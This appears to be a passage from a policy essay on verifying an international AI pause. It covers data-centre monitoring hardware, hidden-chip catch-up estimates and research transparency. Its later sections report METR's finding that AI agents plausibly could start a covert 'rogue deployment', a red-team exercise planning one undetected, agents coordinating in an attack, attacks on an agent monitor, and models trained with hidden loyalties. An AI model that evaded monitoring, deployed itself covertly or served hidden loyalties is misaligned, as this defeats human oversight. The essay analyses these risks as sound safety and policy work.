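Banks, telecommunications companies and governments already use network taps, and Deutsche Börse installed 60 tapping and recording devices for its stock exchange in Frankfurt. But these systems mostly protect their owners against outsiders. A treaty would need taps that remain reliable even when the data centre's owner wants to defeat them.

Two companies were working on larger tests in 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was building a recomputation pilot with taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. To check whether a declared model produced an answer, the pilot uses DiFR, a statistical method for cases where an exact match isn't possible. Amodo was also studying power analysis and memory wipes.

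Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site with H100 servers. In a separate project, a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Its tests could provide stronger evidence than a demonstration by the developer, but Amodo's article reports no results from either project. A rack also holds far fewer chips than the 100,000 or more that a frontier model may need.

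Researchers have also tested software for parts of the verification process. Cankaya mentions a demonstration in which Claude used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to judge whether chips were training a model or running one. The demonstration is a useful start, but a cheating operator would try to make the readings match permitted use.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret data in it, might eventually replace the sealed room. The proofs are slow to produce, but inspectors would need them only for a random sample of the work. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, ten chips could produce about 1,100 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than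 0.28 per cent of the work broke the rules. Cankaya estimates that proofs for a model a hundred times larger would take ten times as much computing, but this extrapolates from much smaller models. Current systems also have trouble reproducing the exact rounding of AI chips.

The complete MIRI system remains a design. Engineers still have to connect the taps and clusters that monitor each other, secure the alarms, and find shielding they can manufacture in large quantities. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop that the Future of Life Institute initiated, with about 40 participants, including Plan A co-author Romeo Dean. Cankaya reports that they mostly agreed on a basic version, in which operators would declare their work and inspectors would check it. The inspectors would use devices that engineers could add to existing data centres without changing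 the chips, and a verification cluster that could send out very little information.

### Cost and time

The published figures are hard to compare directly because they cover different things. Some come from the AI Futures Project. Another, from Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, covers only taps on the connections inside a data centre.

| Who made the estimate | Figure | What it covers |
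|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, reported by Astral Codex Ten | 1–2 years | Getting Plan A's monitoring technology ready |
| AI Futures Project, reported in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* | Single-digit billions of dollars | The initial monitoring hardware |
| The same | Perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre | Monitoring at new sites |
| Cankaya | About 0.2–1.5% of a data centre's total cost, paid upfront | Optical taps on internal connections |
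| Cankaya | Below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally below 1% | A target for his whole system, not an estimate |
| Harack and colleagues | A few years of intense work | Verifying rules on data centre computing |

Monitoring seems affordable. The biggest American technology companies planned to spend $670 billion this year. If monitoring added 0.1 to 1 per cent to that, it would cost between $0.7 billion and $6.7 billion, which is small compared with the cost of delaying the data centres. These estimates are uncertain because nobody has built the whole system, and they may leave out much of the cost of guards, investigations and work slowed by the checks.

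The timetable is less certain than the budget. Scott Alexander, who reports the estimate of one to two years, contributed to Plan A and has recommended grants to groups building the technology. Cankaya wants a system that engineers could install within weeks or months, but they would first have to finish and test it. If a serious effort began in early 2027 and took two years, the technology would be ready for Plan A's deal in 2029. If the effort took the five years that Harack and colleagues allow, the technology would be ready in 2032, and for the first three years of the deal the two governments would have to rely on cruder checks or keep some of their data centres switched off.

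## How long a pause could hold against hidden projects

Monitoring declared data centres does not reveal undeclared chips. Any count will miss some chips, and better algorithms let developers do more with each of them every year. How long a pause can hold therefore depends on how many chips stay hidden and how quickly the compute needed to build a dangerous system falls.

### How many chips could escape

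Plan A's estimate that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips relies on the visibility of big data centres and on sales records. If large sites hold about 99 per cent of AI compute, as the plan assumes, governments would need the records mainly to find the rest and any chips moved out of large sites before the count.

A reader of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, quotes the estimate on which this figure seems to be based. It assumes that China competently diverts chips from a year before the deal and that the United States competently enforces the plan. China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The team gives this range an 80 per cent probability, so a hidden share of 1.5 per cent is slightly above it.

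That range is a share of the world's chips. If China still had about 14 per cent of them, as it did in 2025, hiding 1.4 per cent would mean hiding a tenth of its own. Astral Codex Ten instead applies the 98.5 per cent to each country's chips. On that reading, China could hide only about 0.2 per cent of the world total, a seventh as much.

The team's median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip as the number of H100s that would match it. The scenario has about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, so the median is 0.75 per cent of the total. A side story about a secret Chinese project assumes 500,000, or 0.25 per cent. The team's members had different intuitions about hidden projects while writing, and they say they remain substantially uncertain.

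Chip smuggling provides some independent evidence of how reliable sales records are. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* implies a world stock of about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. If the smuggled chips were about as fast as H100s, the median estimate equals 1.4 per cent of that stock. The smuggling seems to have continued, since Reuters reported in March 2026 that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted chips.

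Hiding chips under a treaty would be harder in one way than smuggling them was. The smugglers only had to deceive American officials and suppliers, who couldn't search Chinese data centres, whereas a treaty would allow searches. But a government hiding its own chips wouldn't need smugglers, and it could order its companies to falsify their records.

A large hidden site would also need a lot of power. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the servers and cooling. At that rate, 1.5 million would need about 2.1 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but a site using hundreds of megawatts would still produce heat and require construction that satellites can see. The AI Futures Project considered a secret Chinese site under a hydroelectric dam and concluded that it would probably fail.

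Past weapons programmes offer mixed evidence on whether a hidden project would be found. Western intelligence agencies discovered Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Fordow before it began operating. But the Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and Western governments had no inside account of its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, far more than a hidden AI project would need.

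### The catch-up calculation

Suppose a hidden project has 1.5 per cent of the world's compute, or about 1/67 of it. If better algorithms multiply what each chip can do by *g* every year, the project's chips can do *g*ᵗ times as much after *t* years. They can do what all the world's compute could do at the start when *g*ᵗ = 67, which takes ln(67)/ln(*g*) years.

The following table gives the result for several hidden shares and rates of progress:

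| Share of compute hidden | Times short | 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 67 | 10.4 years | 3.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 0.25% | 400 | 14.8 years | 5.5 years | 3.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Slowing progress extends a pause more than finding more chips does. Finding 99.9 per cent of chips instead of 98.5 per cent leaves the hidden project with one-fifteenth of the compute, but if progress continues at 3× a year, this gains only about two and a half years. Slowing progress from 3× to 1.5× a year gains more than six years.

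The threefold rate is close to a widely used estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8× efficiency gain per year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3× to 1.8×.

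Aaron Scher, who helped write the MIRI draft treaty, tentatively proposed the sixtyfold rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The rate describes how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once some model has reached it. This is faster than progress at the frontier, partly because followers can learn from the leader's methods and outputs. A hidden project would have the same advantage while catching up with public models, but not once it tried to overtake them.

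The calculation compares the hidden project's compute with the whole world's, though no single company ever had that much. According to a reply in the discussion of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently from the Plan A team, the project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. At 3× a year, it would close that gap in 3.1 years. The calculation also leaves out the work that would remain after catching up, since the companies had not yet built superintelligence when the deal began.

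Chip failures would also delay a hidden project, especially a slow one. One reader of *AI 2040* thought most chips would break after about five years. If a project lost 15 per cent of its chips each year and couldn't replace them, closing the 67-fold gap would take 4.5 years instead of 3.8 at 3× a year, and more than 17 years instead of about 10 at 1.5×.

### Where Plan A's decade comes from

Another reader asked why the secret Chinese project in the side story would take more than ten years to do one year of work. Without a deal, the world would reach superintelligence about a year after the pause began, but the secret project needs until about 2043 just to match top human experts. The AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress, and that the secret project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world had about 100 million for AI research alone.

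A simple model shows how this could produce such a long delay. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to compute raised to the power *a*. A project with 200 times less compute would then need 200ᵃ years to match one year of the world's research. That is 200 years if *a* is 1, about 14 years if *a* is 0.5 (close to the delay in the scenario), and about five years if *a* is 0.3. The AI Futures Project's own model is more detailed, but its result also depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research.

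The catch-up calculation makes the opposite assumption, that the hidden project's algorithms improve at the same rate however little compute it has, as if other people made all the discoveries. A real project would make some discoveries itself and copy others from legal research, especially if that research was public.

The rates were measured while companies were spending heavily to beat each other, hiring more researchers and running larger experiments every year. A pause would remove much of the money and the largest experiments, so progress might be slower than in the past. But AI did little of the research in the years that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied. A hidden project could now use capable models to do research from its first day, so progress might instead be faster.

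One reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithms by more than a factor of two. He imagined an overworked American agency taking months to notice that an Indian company's new training method had made its models more capable, by which time other companies had copied it. If progress took twice as long, a 3× annual gain would become about 1.7×, and the 67-fold gap would close in 7.7 years. Plan A needs a stronger effect, because keeping the gap open for ten years requires an annual gain below about 1.5×. According to a comment in the same discussion, Plan A co-author Romeo Dean has conceded that regulation has to produce most of this slowdown, because publication won't discourage research enough.

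The Plan A team doesn't expect its rules to stop every hidden project. In replies to Mowshowitz's readers, the team estimates a roughly 10 per cent chance that one would reach top-expert AI undetected before 2040. A hidden project would struggle to get secret help from the expert-level AI systems that the deal allows, because inspectors would monitor their use. The team considers political failure a much greater danger. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the team gives the deal a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

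The risk of discovery also grows with time. The sceptical reader thought espionage was more than 70 per cent likely to uncover a secret project. If the chance were 70 per cent over a decade, spread evenly, it would be about 11 per cent a year. A project that needed ten years would have a 30 per cent chance of staying hidden, while one that needed four would have a 62 per cent chance. Slower algorithmic progress would therefore help protect the pause by delaying the project and giving investigators more time to find it.

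Investigators might improve too. In the scenario, AI researchers invent reliable lie detectors in the 2030s, which help convince governments that no secret project exists. In a reply, the team put the chance of such detectors in a world like Plan A's at about two-thirds. They would make the later years of the pause safer than the early ones, when governments would have to rely on today's methods.

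In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says hidden projects are much more worrying if the pause begins after AI has automated coding, and that a deal a year before that point looks very good. A later deal leaves a secret project with fewer advances to make using its own few chips.

### How much compute new algorithms need

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) supports the view that a small project would progress slowly. The team retrained small models without well-known improvements and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain, although an earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Much of the difference came from methods that help more as models grow. The largest gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models was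 therefore much slower than people had assumed.

But finding a method may take much less compute than benefiting from it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, a co-author of the Off Switch proposal, estimated how much compute inventors had needed to develop 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

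The two findings are compatible. Researchers might invent a method on a few chips and learn how valuable it is only later, in a large training run. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could run many such tests, so it wouldn't be limited to small models like those Gundlach and colleagues trained. It would have enough compute to come up with new ideas, but fewer chances to test them at the largest scale.

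Economists have also asked whether more researchers can make up for less compute, which matters if AI provides the researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers and compute could replace each other. In a second version, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, each was of little use without the other. Plan A's long estimate is much more plausible under the second version. The sample is too small to settle which version is right, and none of the companies had to do frontier research with its compute frozen.

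### A method that needs little compute

All these estimates assume gradual progress. Some critics expect someone to discover a completely different method that needs little compute from the start. One commenter on *AI 2040* thinks researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who believes that the important work happens on toy models and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could probably build superintelligence once the method is known.

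The human brain is the best evidence that such a method could exist. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that running a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second (one petaFLOP/s). On that assumption, the median hidden project could run at least 1.5 million simulated brains at normal speed, or 15,000 at a hundred times normal speed. Each of the faster brains could do 25 years of learning in three months. Nobody knows how to build such a simulation, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude.

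The Plan A team replies that there have been few sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses. People have had a long time to think about brain-like designs and have not succeeded, which suggests that the problem is hard. The team would worry more if Plan A put much more effort into finding such a design than the world does now, or if neuroscience made a real advance.

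The weak part of this reply is that Plan A does put much more effort into research. By the mid-2030s it has enormous numbers of expert-level AI systems working on alignment, and the team accepts that alignment probably can't be solved without some algorithmic progress as a side effect. Some of those systems might be asked to look for new kinds of AI that are easier to understand. Inspectors could stop them from looking for more efficient kinds, but the systems might still find one by accident. The past record is therefore reassuring about the first years of the pause, but less so about the 2030s.

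A less extreme version of the problem could arise without a new kind of AI. One reader points out that the fictional company in *AI 2027* used only about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to produce its superintelligent model. At 30 per cent of their top speed, 1.5 million H100s could perform that computation in under three years, and 500,000 could do so in about eight and a half. If this invented figure is roughly right, a hidden project would have enough computing power for the final training run but would lack the method. Plan A's claim of a decade depends on how long the method would take to find.

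### Why the proposals promise different lengths

The proposals' estimates differ mainly because they make different assumptions about hidden chips and algorithms.

| Proposal | How long it should hold | Chips that might escape | What happens to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | About a decade | 1.5% | Regulators slow legal research, and hidden projects lack the compute to go fast |
| MIRI draft agreement | Possibly decades | No overall figure | Governments ban the research and can lower the training limits |
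| Hardwired pause | A decade or more | Less than 0.1% | Gains become slower without large experiments |

The hardwired pause, which replaces training chips with chips that can only run approved models, depends most on an accurate count of the world's chips. Its supporters argue in Mint that a model significantly better than Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips. If the world's stock has grown as AI 2027 forecast, it is now about 36 million H100-equivalents. A hidden project would have at most 36,000 of these if 0.1 per cent were unaccounted for, too few for such a model, but 540,000 if the gap were 1.5 per cent, which might be enough.

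Even with the better count, the pause might not last a decade. If training a model better than Astra takes 300,000 H100-equivalents today, 36,000 would be enough after two years of 3× annual progress. For 36,000 to remain too few for ten years, annual progress would have to stay below about 1.24×, or 1.45× if 15 per cent of the hidden chips failed each year. However, training one such model is much easier than building superintelligence, so a pause that failed to prevent it could still prevent the worst outcome.

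The MIRI draft would need even slower progress to last for decades. If 1.5 per cent of chips escaped, an annual gain of 1.2× would close the gap in 23 years, and 1.1× in 44. Only a very effective research ban could keep progress that slow. Algorithmic progress would also weaken the draft's limit on legal training runs. If efficiency tripled every year, a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match *AI 2027*'s fictional run of 4 × 10²⁸ in less than ten years, even if nobody hid any chips. The draft lets officials lower the limit, but they would have to know how far algorithms had advanced, including in secret projects.

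## Whether publishing all research spreads power or danger

In June 1950 the physicist Niels Bohr asked the United Nations to work towards an "open world", in which each country would know about the others' technical enterprises, including their military preparations. He had joined the Anglo-American atomic project in 1943. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) quotes from three memoranda he had written for American leaders. In the first, for President Roosevelt in 1944, he argued that states could prevent a secret arms race only by revealing far more about their industries and armed forces than they normally would. He thought they would do that only if everyone gained security in return.

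Bohr went further in his memorandum of March 1945, arguing that states would need full access to scientific discoveries and that every major technical enterprise would have to be open to international control. He thought this could work because nobody could make the explosive material without a large and unusual industrial effort. But he also expected simpler methods to appear soon, so he wanted an agreement before the competition began. The dispute over AI research centers on the same two points. Openness is less risky while dangerous work needs huge facilities, and the risk grows as the methods improve.

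Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had already rejected Bohr's approach in September 1944. By 1948 Bohr wanted the United States to offer mutual openness without waiting for a deal on weapons. He wrote that a government that refused would be admitting a lack of confidence in its own cause. The United States made no such offer, and the Korean War began 16 days after the date on his letter.

In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser on nuclear arms control, with initiatives between 1986 and 1989 that opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to international scrutiny. Foreigners could see what the Soviet Union was doing without being told how to build its weapons. It is harder to allow scrutiny without sharing know-how in AI, because the code that shows whether a company is following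 the rules also shows a rival how to train the model.

### What becomes public and what stays closed

Plan A accepts this and publishes both. Its team sets out the details of total research transparency in a supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*. There would be two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres would run only approved models. They would accept any request but send out only verified answers, so that nobody could use them to extract weights. Research data centres would train new models and run experiments. Technology companies would still own them, several to a campus, while American and Chinese monitors made sure that each company logged its work. The information would go into three databases:

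| Database | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights, the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it runs, some training data and some training settings | No human, inside or outside the company |
| Transparent internal | All other research information, including code, prompts and the AI systems' chains of thought | People inside the security boundary |
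| Transparent public | Everything that enters or leaves the research data centre, including what researchers do there and what outsiders ask | Anyone |

Anyone could request an item from the second database, and it would then appear in the third. The team expects nearly all algorithms to become public at once. The main limit is the outgoing connection, which would carry only about one megabyte a second. Users would bid for that capacity, and everything they took out would also go into the free public record.

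At full speed, this connection could carry a trillion one-byte weights in less than 12 days. The speed limit alone therefore doesn't justify Astral Codex Ten's estimate that stealing a model would take decades, at least for a model of that size. But a thief would have to hide the weights in traffic that the whole world could inspect. If only one byte in a thousand could carry stolen data unnoticed, the theft would take about 32 years.

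Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research data centres, with the same access as a company's own researchers. They could experiment on half-trained models, track a model's errors during training, or have an AI analyse the records for them. This access would reveal much more than companies' published papers do. But it would be open only to people who could pay, and a university group would be bidding against large companies for both the chips and the connection.

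Customer data would stay private, with some exceptions. People could use AI for everyday tasks such as medical or legal work without the provider keeping a record, but only with models behind the frontier. Providers would have to log work in dangerous areas, such as building robots or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry these logs, and some ordinary conversations, to the research data centres for safety researchers to study.

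As Forethought describes it, companies could research new algorithms if they published them, and the Consortium would decide only after publication which were too dangerous to use. Monitors in the declared data centres would enforce the decision. The ban would apply to using a method, since knowledge of it can't be taken back once published.

### What METR could not ask

The first argument for publishing all research is that outsiders would find unsafe practices. At present they see only what companies agree to show them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how the companies used those models. The researchers concluded that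 the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

An evaluator who ran this project writes in Planned Obsolescence that every question her team asked needed an obvious connection to misalignment. The team could ask whether any model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said no. But it couldn't ask the companies to describe their training in detail, which might have revealed a problem that nobody had thought of. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

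Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact anything. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the evidence, and for the first exercise inside a company, that group was one person. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes his assignment at Anthropic, which was to imagine that he was an evil Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. He hid his progress from his manager for three weeks. When more people could discuss the findings, they raised a series of new considerations.

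None of this shows that a company suppressed a danger. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. But METR lost months of discussion with other experts and the chance to ask open-ended questions, a loss that no statement about redactions can measure.

Under Plan A, outsiders could examine public records without first knowing what they were looking for. Officials would also have better advice. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* points out that the only experts with the latest information now work for the companies that officials need to regulate. With public records, officials could compare analyses from universities, rival companies and critics, and courts could judge whether a regulator had treated a company fairly. Many more people could also work on alignment, since only a small fraction of those with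 the expertise can currently use the newest models. The team recommends total transparency mainly to improve decisions by governments and companies.

The team admits that publishing everything might also encourage what it calls "safety theater". A company that has to publish embarrassing results has a reason not to run tests that might produce them. Outsiders could run many of the same tests on compute they buy, so this seems a smaller problem than the ones METR has now.

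### Loyalties, enforcement and competition

A model has a hidden loyalty if its developer has trained it to serve a particular person, company or government without telling its users. The model might behave normally for years and reveal the loyalty only in a crisis. The Plan A team says that xAI and Google appear to have occasionally given their models hidden agendas, so blatantly that people noticed. Subtler cases would be much harder to find from a model's answers alone. With a public record of each training step, an investigator could trace a suspicious behaviour back to the data or the reward that caused it.

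The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* goes too far in claiming that this "basically kills" the threat unless Washington and Beijing colluded. No human could read the part of the training data held in the opaque database, and a developer who wanted to hide a loyalty would put the telltale examples there. AI systems could search that database, but they might not recognise what they found, and they could have loyalties of their own. The protection would be much better if the database were small and several rivals each chose a system to search it. Even with these gaps, hiding a loyalty would be far harder than today, when a company can keep its entire training process secret.

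Public records should also make rules easier to enforce. A company that wants to deceive a few overworked auditors can guess what they will check, but it can't predict every analysis that thousands of outsiders might run on its logs. The rules could also be less exact. As Planned Obsolescence notes, many companies say they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' chains of thought, and several have trained on them by accident. A regulator would struggle to define "too much" in advance, but researchers at a rival company could look at the code and object straight away.

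The fourth argument is that rivals would catch up by copying the leaders' methods. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo compares the result to food with an ingredient label, because customers would know what was in each AI and could choose among many similar ones. If one country used its models for propaganda, its citizens might get the truth from another country's models, but only if their government let them use those. A newcomer with the published methods would still need the chips.

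### What publication gives away

The most serious objection is that hidden projects would read the public record too. The Plan A team compared its proposal with two more secretive systems that would still allow research. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a security boundary alongside American and Chinese auditors, and the public would see only redacted reports. Under algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors would not be allowed to leave the site or send information out. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each:

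| System | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Who can judge whether the research is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | About 67% | Anyone |
| Filtered transparency | About 47% | People inside the boundary, and outsiders as far as the redactions allow |
| Algorithmic security | About 14% | People on the site |

The first figure is below 100 per cent because some progress comes from large datasets, which would not all become public. The team calls the estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts.

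For example, if legal research made algorithms 100 times more efficient, and the percentages apply to the logarithm of that gain, a hidden project would get a 22-fold improvement under total transparency, about ninefold under filtered transparency and about twofold under algorithmic security. Filtering is only partly effective because researchers go home remembering the ideas. Keeping researchers on the site is much more effective, but governments would have to trust the decisions of the auditors inside, with little way to check their reasons.

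The team replies that keeping algorithms secret from a determined state is extremely difficult, so it would rather have few new ones to leak. Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to transfer. In Forethought's critique, Davidson suggests something similar for his own version of the plan. Developers would favour algorithms that work only with huge amounts of compute. They would also design chips and software to suit each other, so that the best software would run badly on a hidden project's hardware.

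New methods might also strengthen open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because improving a finished model can take far less compute than training one from scratch. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would limit how capable a model people could start from, but the best models from before the ban would remain available permanently, and each published technique could make them a little more dangerous.

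Publishing all research would end the United States' lead in algorithms, and the country couldn't take the knowledge back if the deal collapsed. In the scenario, Davidson notes, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. If both sides then lost their new data centres, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China, but China would still know everything it had learned from the published research. He fears this could help China win a later race and produce a single global dictator. Even so, he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. The Plan A team doesn't dispute the cost to American companies, and it expects the leading ones and much of the executive branch to oppose the policy.

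Companies would also have less reason to invent. A patent makes an invention public too, but gives the inventor temporary exclusive rights in exchange. Plan A deliberately offers no such reward, so that companies will spend less on finding better algorithms. The team's example is a method that makes an AI reason in ways people can't read. A company has little reason to develop such a method if it expects rivals to copy it immediately. If only auditors could see the work, the company would keep its advantage and have a motive to persuade them that the method was harmless. But the same rule also discourages inventions everyone should want, such as cheaper ways to monitor AI.

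Other critics think publication would speed up research. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader argues that most advances in AI came from people giving their discoveries away. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Publication would probably both slow and speed up research, since companies would do less of it but everyone could build on what they found. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and Plan A works only if the slowdown is larger or regulators compensate for the speedup.

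Publishing an algorithm also can't be undone, whereas a government can end an auditor's access. Davidson adds that a country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods published by then almost at once. Plan A relies mainly on Mutually Assured Compute Destruction to deter this, since a country that lost its new data centres would have far less compute to run them on.

### One discovery under two sets of rules

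In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research itself. They worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones, and cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress in one step. Another advance of that size could weaken an agreement before officials had time to react.

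Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train language models with half the compute. Under Plan A, its code and results go into the records, and rivals can soon test the method. If the models remain easy to monitor, regulators might allow the method. The ceiling on capability would still apply, so companies could use the saved compute for safety measures, such as longer and more readable reasoning. If the method made the reasoning unreadable, regulators could ban it from every declared data centre.

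A hidden project could use published research. If a discovery doubled training efficiency, a project with 500,000 chips could train models as if it had a million. When efficiency triples every year, copying that discovery would save the project less than eight months. If regulators had slowed efficiency growth to 1.5× a year, it would save about 20 months. So the more Plan A slows research, the more time a hidden project saves by copying each discovery.

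Under the MIRI draft, looking for the method would already be illegal. If someone came across it by accident, perhaps while improving a self-driving car, they would have to keep it secret. Officials could halve the main training limit to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so that legal training runs would not produce stronger models. But every government could infer from a sudden change in the limit that someone had found a twofold gain, which might encourage some of them to look for it. Officials could avoid this by lowering the limit a little every year, whether or not anyone had discovered anything.

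The secret probably wouldn't last for ever. If 20 people knew the method, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance every year of passing it on, the chance of a leak within ten years would be about 87 per cent. Keeping the method secret is still much better than giving it to a hidden project on the first day. But outside experts couldn't check the officials' judgement that the method was dangerous, or use it to make AI safer.

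If a discovery brings a twofold gain, the choice between the two regimes is close. If it made it possible to train a superintelligence on a few hundred chips, Plan A would publish it, and inspectors could not find every building with enough hardware. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely such a discovery is. Supporters of Plan A think that dangerous methods will keep needing large data centres, which governments can control even when everyone knows the method. One supporter estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. People who want to restrict research think someone could find a method that needs little compute, and that even a small chance of publishing it is too much.

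Secrecy would not make such a discovery safe either. The same discussion covers a system in which American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories but keep the results from everyone else. Another participant asks what would then stop either government from running the superintelligence in secret. The reader who proposed the restrictions concedes the point, and still puts the chance of extinction within three years of the discovery at 95 per cent. He favours secrecy because it would delay that moment.

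The AI Futures Project replied that limiting what researchers may tell each other would damage public understanding of AI risks, in addition to raising the usual objections to restricting speech. The project was open to such limits if there were political will and someone found a way to reduce the harm. Its reply matters less to someone who thinks almost any further progress will end in disaster, because on that view better public information would not help regulators find a safe way forward.

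### What partial disclosure reveals

Governments could stop well short of both policies. Current arrangements give outsiders some information while companies keep their methods:

| Arrangement | What the public learns | What only evaluators or officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report | Its findings, after the companies' redactions | Answers to questions the companies accepted, and what the internal models can do |
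| Evaluators inside a company | A summary of what they found | How the company's safeguards work and where they fail |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Each large developer's safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Serious incidents, and summaries of risks from models in internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks | Serious incidents, within 72 hours |
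| The EU's AI Act | A summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model | Technical documents on design and training, if the EU's AI Office asks; serious incidents with the most powerful models |

Evaluators can do useful work even with narrow access. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Amodei wants evaluators to have this kind of access permanently. Such exercises benefit both the company and the public, but the public has to trust a few people's summary of something it can't see.

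Outside reviewers of a company's own report get limited access to evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* could draw on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report. The reviewers try to tell readers where their conclusions depend on unpublished evidence, so that readers know which claims they have to take on trust, though they still can't check them.

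Voluntary access also depends on the company's goodwill, so outsiders will learn least about the developers that most need scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. It gives failing overall safety grades to xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French).

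The laws deal with this by making some disclosure compulsory, but companies still write most of what they disclose. California lets them remove trade secrets from the published documents. A duty to report incidents covers only those a company has noticed. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until 20 July, so a reporting deadline that started at discovery would not have produced a warning during the attack. With live public logs, an outsider might have seen hundreds of agents coordinating on an improvised message board before the company did.

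Reporting everything to regulators alone would catch more and protect companies' secrets from competitors. But it would leave the judgement to a few officials, who might lack expertise or share a company's interests. The Plan A team worries that American auditors could overlook a political bias they agreed with, and that Chinese auditors might be too busy to notice it or might not care. Regulators could reduce this risk by letting independent scientists examine the same records under confidentiality rules.

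The partial versions don't give competitors the methods, so they do little to help rivals catch up. Someone who mainly fears concentration of power will therefore find them inadequate. They are more useful against unsafe practices and hidden loyalties, provided that evaluators can ask open-ended questions and examine the training process themselves. The METR evaluator would prefer total transparency, but she expects governments to settle for a more limited system of outside audits and thinks it could achieve a great deal. Governments can also expand such a system gradually and correct their mistakes. They could start with the question METR was unable to ask, by requiring each company to describe its training in detail to independent experts, and decide later whether to publish the algorithms.

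## Whether a violation would be punished

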